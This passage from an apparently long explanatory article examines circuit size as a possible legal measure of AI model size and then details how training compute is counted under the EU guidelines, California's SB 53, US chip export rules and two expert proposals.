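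Anyone who knows a network's layout can find an upper limit on its circuit size by counting the gates its arithmetic needs. Jacot allows 10 gates for adding one pair of binary digits with a carry. At that rate, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes about 620 gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes another 320. A dense model with 70 billion 8-bit weights does one such multiplication and addition per weight for each token. Leaving aside attention scores and other smaller steps, the smallest circuit needs at most about 7 × 10^13 gates per token, and could need far fewer.

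### Circuits and programs

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also doesn't depend on how a function happens to be written. A program can repeat the same few lines a trillion times, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for every step. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation fits on a few pages, but the same search written as a circuit would be too large to build, though a smaller circuit that plays perfectly might exist. For a language model, the size of the compressed file puts an upper limit on program length, and the work done per answer puts an upper limit on circuit size.

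No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few added lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This slightly longer program would then describe that string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

This argument doesn't apply to circuit size because there are only finitely many circuits of each size, so one can in principle test them all. According to Jacot, there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and at most two inputs, each from one of T places. For 11 gates, this limit is already about 10^28.

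### The minimum circuit size problem

Computer scientists study this search as the minimum circuit size problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines the problem as deciding, given a number s and a function's truth table, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. The truth table lists the function's output for every possible input. People have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and no known algorithm is much better than trying the circuits one by one.

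The minimum circuit size problem belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a fast program can check a proposed solution. Here the program checks a proposed circuit by running it on every row of the table. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory, tried and failed to prove that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete, and nobody has proved it since.

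Even so, there is good evidence that the problem is hard. Murray and Williams point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that a fast algorithm for it would rule out pseudorandom functions, which are used throughout cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit, but no fast test can distinguish its outputs from random bits. Nearly every table of random bits needs a large circuit, so a fast algorithm for computing circuit size could distinguish the two.

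The evidence on whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete is mixed. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango (2023) proved a version of it for circuits that can consult a shared random function, and considers this the strongest evidence so far. Variants in which the truth table covers only some of the inputs are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. However, in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, Mazor and Pass (2026) study a "gap" version, where the task is only to distinguish functions with small circuits from functions that need much larger ones. They show, under cryptographic assumptions, that one natural type of proof cannot establish that this version is NP-hard. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) then used a looser type of proof to show that a related gap problem is NP-hard, again under unproved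 assumptions.

AI systems settled many old questions in this field in the autumn of 2026, but this one apparently remained open as of early December. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none is about the minimum circuit size problem.

One of the autumn's results removed some of the evidence for hardness. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) concerns circuits without NOT gates. Its hardness results assume the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The new algorithm is still very slow, so the refutation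 doesn't make small circuits easy to find.

The status of the problem matters less to a regulator than it seems, because even a fast algorithm would have to read the truth table. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible inputs of just ten tokens. The realistic task is to start from one description of a function and find a smaller one. This looks harder still, because checking a replacement means showing that it agrees with the original on every input. For logical formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse intermediate results, *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) shows that the task is among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

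### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

To prove that a function has a circuit of a certain size, it is enough to produce one. The 11-gate circuit above proves that C(f, 0.01) ≤ 11. Proving that the function needs 11 gates would require ruling out every circuit with ten or fewer.

Counting circuits gives a lower bound on circuit size for most functions. A table of 2^20 random bits (about a million) can take 2^1,048,576 different values, but the formula (3T²)^T gives fewer than 2^940,000 circuits with 30,000 gates. Almost every such table therefore needs more than 30,000 gates, though counting cannot show whether a particular table is one of the rare exceptions.

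Progress on proving lower bounds for particular functions has been very slow. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) cites two of the best results for functions of n bits, which are lower bounds of about 5n gates and, for circuits that can use any two-input gate, about 3.1n. For a million input bits, these bounds are about five million and three million gates, compared with the 7 × 10^13 gates in the written-out language model.

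In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved a lower bound that grows faster than n for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) gives the bound as n times a power of log n and says that earlier bounds for Boolean circuits on problems of this kind were only linear. OpenAI had proved the bound as a step in a paper on matrix multiplication, and two outside mathematicians noticed its significance. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation to ordinary logic circuits and lists a numerical value for the bound's constant η as still open.

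The same month, Anthropic proved a much larger bound for algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply whole numbers or fractions instead of combining bits. Computing the permanent of an n × n matrix, a relative of the determinant, needs 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) such gates, which grows faster than any fixed power of n (Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now expects a proof before long that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to live to see one.

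Even that proof would not help an agency much, because it would show how fast circuits must grow as a mathematically defined problem gets larger, while the agency would need a number for one file of trained weights.

### Averages of simple functions

Jacot's approach is to ask how circuit size grows as the permitted error shrinks, and then to look for a quantity in the network's weights that tracks this growth. Suppose that for every ε,

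C(f, ε) ≤ (M/ε)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how fast f gets harder to approximate as ε shrinks. Halving ε multiplies the limit by 2^γ. The smallest M that works measures the size of f for that γ.

When γ is greater than 2, functions with small M form a nearly convex set, so averages of such functions also have fairly small M. This is surprising because the obvious circuit for the average of a thousand functions contains a separate circuit for each one. Jacot proves that the M of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the individual M's, where the constant depends on γ but not on the number of functions.

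The proof uses random sampling, or Monte Carlo. To estimate an average of very many functions, we can draw some at random and average those. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² draws, however many functions there are. To keep the total circuit small, Jacot uses many draws with small, rough circuits, then adds corrections from fewer draws with more accurate circuits, and finer corrections from even fewer draws.

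Each level halves the error, which makes one circuit 2^γ times larger. The corrections also get smaller, so the number of draws can fall by a factor of 2^((γ+2)/2). The total number of gates in a level therefore changes by a factor of 2^((γ−2)/2) from one level to the next. With γ = 4, for example, a circuit becomes 16 times larger, the number of draws falls to an eighth and the total number of gates doubles. If γ is above 2, the last level dominates the total and needs only a limited number of draws, so the whole circuit is about as large as one accurate circuit for one function. If γ is below 2, sampling takes at least 1/ε² gates, which is more than a single function needs. Jacot therefore calls the range above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo".

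Language models seem to be well within that range. Jacot puts γ at about 18, based on how slowly their test error falls as the training data grows. With that value, halving ε would multiply the limit on circuit size by about 260,000. This estimate of γ is rough because the formula behind it gives an upper limit on squared error, and language models are trained on a different kind of error.

Convexity rules out misleading local minima, but the smallest circuit can still be hard to find. Jacot notes that a direct search based on the theorem would take impractically long in the worst case, and has not yet proved that ordinary training finds functions with nearly minimal circuits.

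### Random pruning

Deleting connections at random links circuits to weights. The deletion works by multiplying each parameter θ_i by P_i/λ_i, where P_i is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i. This keeps the parameter's average value the same. If λ_i is small, P_i is usually 0 and the connection disappears, while the few connections that survive become larger to compensate.

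Let s_i = |θ_i|·‖∂f/∂θ_i‖. The second factor is the root mean square, over the inputs, of the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. For small changes,

average squared error ≈ Σ s_i²/λ_i, and average number of surviving connections ≤ Σ λ_i.

Connections with a large s_i should have a better chance of survival. The best choice for a target error ε is λ_i = s_i·R_lin/ε², where

R_lin = Σ |θ_i|·‖∂f/∂θ_i‖.

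Substituting this into the first expression gives ε², and the second becomes R_lin²/ε². A network with a small R_lin therefore needs only about R_lin²/ε² connections, however many it has now. A circuit can do the arithmetic for each of those connections with a modest number of gates.

R_lin is invariant under rescaling. Suppose a rescaling multiplies each parameter θ_i by a factor t_i and leaves the function the same for every setting of the parameters:

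f(t_1θ_1, t_2θ_2, …) = f(θ_1, θ_2, …).

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ_i shows that the new derivative is the old one divided by t_i. The parameter is multiplied by t_i, so the product of parameter and derivative is unchanged. Every term of R_lin, and therefore the sum, stays the same.

In the one-neuron network, let the inputs 1 and −1 be equally likely. The derivative with respect to w is 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so its root mean square is 2.12, and multiplying by w = 2 gives 4.24. The derivative with respect to a is 2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so its root mean square is 1.41, and multiplying by a = 3 also gives 4.24. R_lin is the sum of these two terms, 8.49. Rescaling by 10 changes w to 20 and a to 0.3, and the terms become 20 × 0.212 and 0.3 × 14.1, which both still equal 4.24. With ε = 1, the pruning estimate gives an upper limit of 72 connections for a network that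 has two, so the estimate is informative only for networks that are large compared with R_lin²/ε².

The proof covers any change that multiplies parameters individually, including changes to the units of the inputs. It does not cover changes that mix parameters, such as applying the free matrix A in attention. For example, a score computed as 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 can also be computed as 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1). If the output is that score, this change raises R_lin from 2 to 6.

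### The full measure and the two-sided bound

The pruning estimate ignores how deletions in different layers interact. To get a theorem, Jacot replaces R_lin with a larger quantity, R, for residual networks, whose blocks add to a running total as a transformer's do. Block ℓ multiplies the running total by a matrix V_ℓ, applies ReLU, and multiplies by W_ℓ. With the minimum taken over the permitted choices of D,

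R^(2/3) = min [ ‖D_0·W_in·S‖^(2/3) + Σ ‖D_ℓ·|W_ℓ|·|V_ℓ|·H_(ℓ−1)‖^(2/3) + ‖W_out·H_L‖^(2/3) ].

Here ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries, and |W| and |V| replace every weight by its absolute value. W_in and W_out carry the input into the running total and the output out of it, and S holds the widths of the input ranges. H holds the largest absolute value that each entry of the running total ever takes. D holds a weight for each entry, large enough to cover how strongly the output can respond to it. (Jacot writes C for the matrix called H here.)

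R is also invariant under rescaling. Multiplying a neuron's row of V by c and dividing its column of W by c doesn't change the product |W||V| or the running totals that determine H and D. One can also rescale an entry of the running total by changing all the matrices that write to it and read from it. This multiplies H by c and divides D by c, so the factors cancel in every term.

The table gives both measures for versions of the one-neuron function. For R, the inputs range from −1 to 1 and the network has one residual block.

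| Version | R_lin | R | Gates in the smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, a = 3 | 8.49 | 40.8 | At most 11 for ε = 0.01 |
| Rescaled by 10 | 8.49 | 40.8 | Same |
| Neuron split in two | 8.49 | 40.8 | Same |
| Cancelling pair added | 22.6 | 57.5 | Same |
| Output in a unit ten times smaller | 84.9 | 408 | Same for ε = 0.1 |

The cancelling pair raises both measures because they use absolute values, as the path norm does, so neither measure depends on the function alone. To get a measure that does, we would have to find the network with the lowest R among all networks that compute the function, which is another search with no known shortcut.

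The first half of Jacot's main result is an upper bound. For any γ above 2, a network with measure R has

C(f, ε) ≤ (k·R/ε)^γ,

where k depends on γ and on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and grows without limit as γ approaches 2. A low R therefore guarantees a small circuit. The second half goes the other way: a function with small circuits can also be approximated by residual networks with low R, provided that it is smooth enough.

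If the best networks need an R of about ε^(1−ω) to reach error ε, the first half of the result gives circuits of about ε^(−2ω) gates, but the second half needs circuits of about ε^(−ω) gates to guarantee such networks. Converting a circuit into a network and back can therefore square the number of gates in the worst case, which would turn 10^13 into 10^26. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, and shows that the gap between the two gate counts is much smaller for functions built as chains of smooth steps.

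The smoothness condition excludes some very simple functions. For example, a single NOT gate applied to the sign bit determines whether x is negative, but its output jumps at zero. A network that approximates this jump more closely must be steeper, which increases R without limit. R is therefore partly a measure of steepness. The second half also counts gates in a way that penalises deep circuits, and it requires a small error on every input, not just on average.

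None of this yet applies to deployed language models, because Jacot's networks have ReLU blocks and no attention or normalisation layers. The constants in the bounds are also polynomial in the numbers of inputs and outputs. That might be harmless in a theorem, but it is a serious problem for a legal limit on a model that reads thousands of tokens and scores 100,000 possible next tokens.

### Large circuits without capability

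A large circuit need not do anything useful, and a random table is the clearest example. By the earlier counting argument, almost every table of 2^20 random bits needs more than 30,000 gates. A circuit that multiplies any two 32-bit numbers needs at most about 11,000, the number used by the school method, even though it handles 2^64 pairs. A circuit-size limit of 20,000 gates would therefore cover nearly all such tables but exempt the multiplier.

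Circuit size depends on how much irregular detail a function contains as well as how much work it does, regardless of whether the function is useful. A language model that had memorised a large collection of random strings, like those in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, would need a large circuit to reproduce them. An untrained network with random values might need a larger circuit than the same network after training, if training favours simple functions, as Jacot argues.

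A low circuit size tells us more about a model's capability than a high one does. A model with a small circuit cannot do a task that requires a large one, so a low circuit size would in principle guarantee a limit on capability. But nobody can prove that a dangerous task needs a particular large number of gates, so a legislator would have no basis for choosing the threshold.

### Circuit size in a statute

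Again, we can only infer how circuit size would work in a statute. It is the most invariant measure so far, because no rewrite that preserves a model's function can change it. But an agency would need a lower bound on circuit size to show that a model is over the threshold, and nobody can supply a useful one for a language model. A developer could show that a model is under the threshold just by producing a small enough circuit that computes the same function.

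A statute could allow for this by presuming that a model's size is the number of gates in its own arithmetic, and letting the developer rebut this with a smaller circuit that does the same job. The EU similarly lets developers rebut its presumption about training compute. An auditor could check the rebuttal by running the model and the circuit on a sample of inputs, because C(f, ε) normally depends on the average error. The presumed size would be known before training, since it follows from the model's layout.

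But the presumed size would then decide most cases, and it is roughly the number of active parameters multiplied by a fixed number of gates. The law would in effect be using a parameter count again, which is the same whether or not the network has been trained.

Developers could also abuse the rebuttal by exploiting ε and the choice of inputs. Suppose a developer distils a large model into a small one that matches it on ordinary conversation but can't do chemistry. If chemistry makes up a tiny part of the reference text, the small model's average error could still be below ε, and the small model would count as proof that the large one is small. The developer could then release the large model with its chemistry ability intact. A stricter ε would make this harder, but it would also rule out honest rebuttals, and at the rate Jacot estimates for language models, even slightly lowering ε could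 greatly increase the number of gates required.

R_lin is the most practical part of this work. An auditor with the weights could estimate it from the kind of derivatives that training software already calculates, without the sampler settings that make the local learning coefficient unreliable. However, its connection to circuit size is only a heuristic. The proved bound uses R, which requires the largest possible response of the output to each entry of the running total, and that is very hard to calculate exactly for a large network. Either measure, taken from one file of weights, can at best show that a small circuit exists, because a high value might mean that the function is complicated or only that somebody has added pairs of neurons that cancel.

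## Training compute and how it is counted

The enacted size thresholds all count the operations used in training. Rewriting the finished model, for example by rescaling a neuron, factorising a matrix or packing two parameters into one entry, doesn't change that count because the training has already happened. This holds for every layout and doesn't depend on any theorem about ReLU.

The drawback of training compute is that an auditor cannot determine it from the weights alone. Suppose a developer trains a network for a month, then runs the same program for a second month with the step size set to zero. The training compute doubles, but the parameters don't change, so the files saved after the first and second months are identical.

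Evidence of training compute has to come from records. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say developers should record the size of the chip cluster in each phase, how long each phase lasted, how heavily the chips were used, the layout of the network, and the assumptions behind the estimate. To check these records, they suggest consulting usage data from cloud companies and looking more closely at any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They wrote the study as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and it does not state the Commission's position.

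### Six operations per parameter per token

The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token, or 2N operations for N active parameters.

The backward pass works out how the error depends on every weight. For one table of weights W with input x, let g be the list of rates at which the error changes with each of the table's outputs. The computer needs two products:

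- Wᵀg, which gives the rates for the table's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer
- g·xᵀ, which gives the rates for the weights themselves

Each product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass costs 4N per token. With D training tokens, the total matches the formula that the European Commission gives for dense models:

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

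Adjusting the weights takes a few more operations per parameter, but only once per batch of many thousands or millions of tokens, so the formula ignores them. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.00 × 10^25,

which is the European threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. D includes repeats. One of the European Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

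The formula also leaves out attention scores, which compare each token with earlier ones and so cost more in longer texts. Kaplan and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on scaling laws, put the extra cost at roughly

(tokens of context) / (12 × width)

as a fraction of the rest, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that the network carries for each token. Llama 3.1-405B has a width of 16,384, so the fraction is about 4 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent for texts of 131,072. Only about 5 per cent of its training used the very long texts. According to Erben and colleagues, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for this model and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 or 7 per cent.

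The European Commission's guidelines cite Kaplan's paper but seem to misstate this condition. They treat a dense model as large enough for the formula if its number of parameters, rather than its width, is well above a twelfth of the context length. A network with a million parameters and a context of 100,000 tokens would pass that test, although attention could dominate its training compute.

Training sometimes freezes part of a network. A frozen weight is still used in the forward pass and in passing gradients back to earlier layers, but the computer skips the product g·xᵀ, so the weight requires four operations per token instead of six. Fine-tuning with methods such as LoRA, which freeze nearly all the original weights, takes about 4ND operations.

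### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform in the number format used, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

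Utilisation is the least reliable part of the calculation. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The European Commission assumed 50 per cent when it estimated the compute of an image model from its 200,000 chip-hours, and got about 10^23, the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 30 per cent, the result would have been 6.5 × 10^22.

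The two methods are not always independent. Developers commonly report "model FLOP utilisation", which is the number of tokens processed per second divided by the maximum the chips could process. That maximum is the chips' peak speed divided by the operations needed per token, which is about 6N. Using this utilisation in the hardware formula therefore gives 6ND again. An independent check requires measuring the operations the chips actually performed.

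Training compute measured from chip usage is usually higher than the 6ND estimate (six operations per parameter per training token), because chips often do some of the work twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out, so a developer who measured 8ND could subtract a quarter.

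Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. This margin is narrower than the usual disagreement between methods. Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the largest difference was about a factor of two, even though some inputs were guesses.

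The study proposes requiring both estimates and averaging them. Its main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 0.72 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10^25, below it.

A regulator who wanted only one method would choose the hardware count. Outsiders can check it roughly from what they know of a company's chips, and it reveals less about the network's design. However, it is poor at separating activities, because current tools can't measure each program's utilisation when two share a chip. A rule that counted one program and exempted the other would therefore force the developer to run them on separate machines.

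### Number formats, fused operations and zeros

Halving the number of bits in a number format typically doubles a chip's operations per second, so a cluster can perform twice as many operations in a month at 8 bits as at 16 bits. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, arguing that models trained with the same number of operations in 32-bit and 16-bit formats differ only marginally in capability. Under this rule, changing the format does not change the 6ND estimate, but the hardware method has to use the chip's peak speed for the training format.

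Integer arithmetic, which California includes and the EU does not, is harder to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses BitNet, a design in which each weight uses about one bit and most multiplications become additions. It estimates that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16, but it gets this figure by comparing the operations' energy use. The number of additions does not fall nearly that far. Converting energy into operations also contradicts the rule that every operation counts the same.

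The 6 in the formula 6ND counts a multiplication and its addition as two operations, even when the chip fuses them into a single instruction. Counting each fused pair once would give 3ND. The EU guidelines give the formula with a 6, which implies that fused operations count as two. The definition in SB 53 has no formula and does not mention fused operations.

Some chips can skip weights that are zero. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 includes a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip skips half the weights. Using this figure for a run without skipping would double the count. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations that involve non-zero weights. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would include multiplications by zero, arguing that the hardware performs them and developers often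 use zeros to improve the model. The two positions differ only when a chip multiplies by a zero instead of skipping it.

### A chip measure weighted by bit length

United States export controls on AI chips take the opposite approach to number formats and weight each operation by its length. The problem is older than AI chips. From the early 1990s until 2006, the export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second and multiplied the speed by a factor for word length:

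L = 1/3 + (bits per word) / 96.

The factor was 1 for 64-bit words, 2/3 for 32-bit words and 1/2 for 16-bit words. It only partly offset the speed gained by using shorter words. A processor that doubled its speed by halving its words from 64 to 32 bits would have had a rating a third higher, since 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that writes these rules, replaced the rating with one that counted only operations on 64 bits or more, which excluded calculations in the short formats that AI later adopted.

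The agency's October 2022 rule weighted speed by bit length again, this time in full proportion. It covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. The product is 4,992 in both cases, so Nvidia could not have brought the chip under the limit by quoting its speed in the other format.

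For the Chinese market, Nvidia produced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similar variant of the H100. The rule covered neither chip because their data transfer rates did not meet its second condition.

In October 2023 the agency dropped the data-exchange condition and defined

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × bit length.

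The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Under the rule's notes, if a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts, and speeds must be those for tables without skipped zeros. The rule covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have a performance density of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The density test stops a company from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A second band of controls starts at 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 2,368.

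The weighted measure changes very little when the number format changes, but it measures the capacity of a chip. A legal threshold for training could also multiply each operation by its bit length, though no enacted threshold does. The example run of 10^25 operations would then come to 1.6 × 10^26 bit-operations at 16 bits and 8 × 10^25 at 8 bits. A developer could therefore halve the measured size by choosing the shorter format, and would probably get a model that is nearly as capable. A plain count of operations would be the same for both formats.

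| Change from 16 to 8 bits | Plain count of operations | Count weighted by bit length |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and same data, in half the time | Unchanged | Halves |
| Same chips for the same time, on twice the data | Doubles | Unchanged |

The unweighted count suits a law about models, while the weighted count suits a law about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this distinction in 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the export of weights for models trained with more than 10^26 unweighted operations. In May 2025, the agency announced that it would rescind the framework.

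### What the EU guidelines and SB 53 include

SB 53's counting rule, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers the original training run and the developer's later modifications. It does not mention failed runs, synthetic data or helper models. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it neither uses nor intends to use enough compute of its own to cross the threshold.

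From 1 January 2027, the department must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A longer list of inclusions would close gaps but make it harder to determine and verify whether the law applies.

The EU counts training compute differently for its two thresholds. For the threshold of 10^23, which identifies general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. (The Commission's first draft suggested about 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.) For the threshold of 10^25, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributes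 to the model's capabilities. The activities described below count only toward this higher threshold, unless they directly update the parameters.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by the same model or another one, can add a great deal to the compute count. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate it, including those for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Suppose a generator with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating all the tokens takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 operations, while training a model of the same size on the 1 trillion it keeps takes 6 × 10^23.

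Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Under this wording, a developer could apparently generate a dataset, publish it and exclude that compute from its total. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which should discourage most companies.

For reinforcement learning, counting only parameter updates can miss most of the compute, which goes into generating the answers. The most extreme case in Erben and colleagues' study is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on the move took about 10^11. A rule that ignored the search would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. The Commission's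 guidelines cover the answers that a language model generates during reinforcement learning under their treatment of private synthetic data, but they exempt the training of reward models.

The guidelines also exempt evaluations and exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Compute used in a failed data-generation experiment does not count if the developer discards the results. When a developer combines the weights of several models, the compute used to produce all of them counts.

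### Modified models and the one-third rule

Companies often train someone else's model further. The EU guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The European Commission chose a relative test because the same additional data costs more compute on a larger model. The formula shows how this works out. If the original used 6ND operations and the modification trains all the parameters on M further tokens, the test is

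6NM > ⅓ × 6ND, which reduces to M > D/3.

The number of parameters, N, cancels. The example model was trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, so a company would need about 5.6 trillion more. If the company froze the original weights and trained a small addition, each token would take about 4N operations, and the company would need about 8.4 trillion tokens.

If a company modifying a model does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. A company that exceeds the limit must document only its own changes and data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the company, as its new provider, takes on the duties of that class.

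The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present. The test applies to each modification separately. If three unconnected companies in succession each added 30 per cent of the original compute, the total would almost double without any of them meeting the test. The Commission could still intervene, since the test is only indicative.

California considered a fixed limit instead. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the vetoed bill SB 1047 covered any model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 per cent of the compute of an original model trained with 10^26 operations, which is close to the European fraction, but 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27. A fixed limit therefore becomes stricter in relative terms as models grow.

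### Two proposals for fuller rules

By default, the JRC study's framework counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, it counts computation that either directly updates the final model or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search counts under the second criterion because the search's value as training material depended on how well the program played at that moment.

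Synthetic text that other models could use equally well fails both questions, so the framework excludes the compute used to generate it, much as nobody counts the effort behind an ordinary dataset. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation. The framework also differs from the Commission's rule on combined models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

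The second rule requires reporting both estimates. The third exempts minor activities from detailed tracking if together they take less than 20 per cent of the total, which is about the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. One such activity is the preference training of Tülu 405B, in which the model learned to favour the better of two answers. This training used about 150 million tokens, with 6ND operations for the model and 2ND for a frozen reference copy. The total was about 5 × 10^20 operations. Training the base model took about 4 × 10^25 operations.

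However, an exemption based on share of compute can exclude the training that matters most. According to the study, DeepSeek spent roughly 20 per cent of R1's compute on later training that disproportionately improved the model's reasoning. The framework therefore lets the regulator request a detailed compute count for any technique, however small its share.

Casper and colleagues start from the worry that developers will move work into whatever category is exempt. They propose seven principles:

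1. Count everything that a developer spends on a project, including discarded branches, data preparation and the training of teacher models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the model that helped to teach it.
2. Leave out open resources that others provide for free, because their compute is often impossible to trace and everybody has access to them anyway. A developer's own recent releases, for instance from the previous six months, could still count.
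3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing illegal images from training data, so that the law does not discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, as when a developer buys answers from another company's model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, either of which is enough to trigger the law. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot.
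7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

The second principle would close the gap for developers who publish their own synthetic data. The sixth would have changed SB 1047, which covered a model trained from scratch only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either figure.

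The third principle is the most doubtful. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably plausibly improves both safety and capabilities. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and would require a rigorous justification for each exemption, but the agency would have to judge those justifications.

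The two groups also disagree about the counting guidance that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published in 2024. Erben's group builds on it, while Casper's group objects that it leaves out recomputation and discarded branches, which would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

| Activity | EU guidelines (10^25 threshold) | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
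|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, with rejected samples | Not mentioned | Excluded if other models could use it | Counted |
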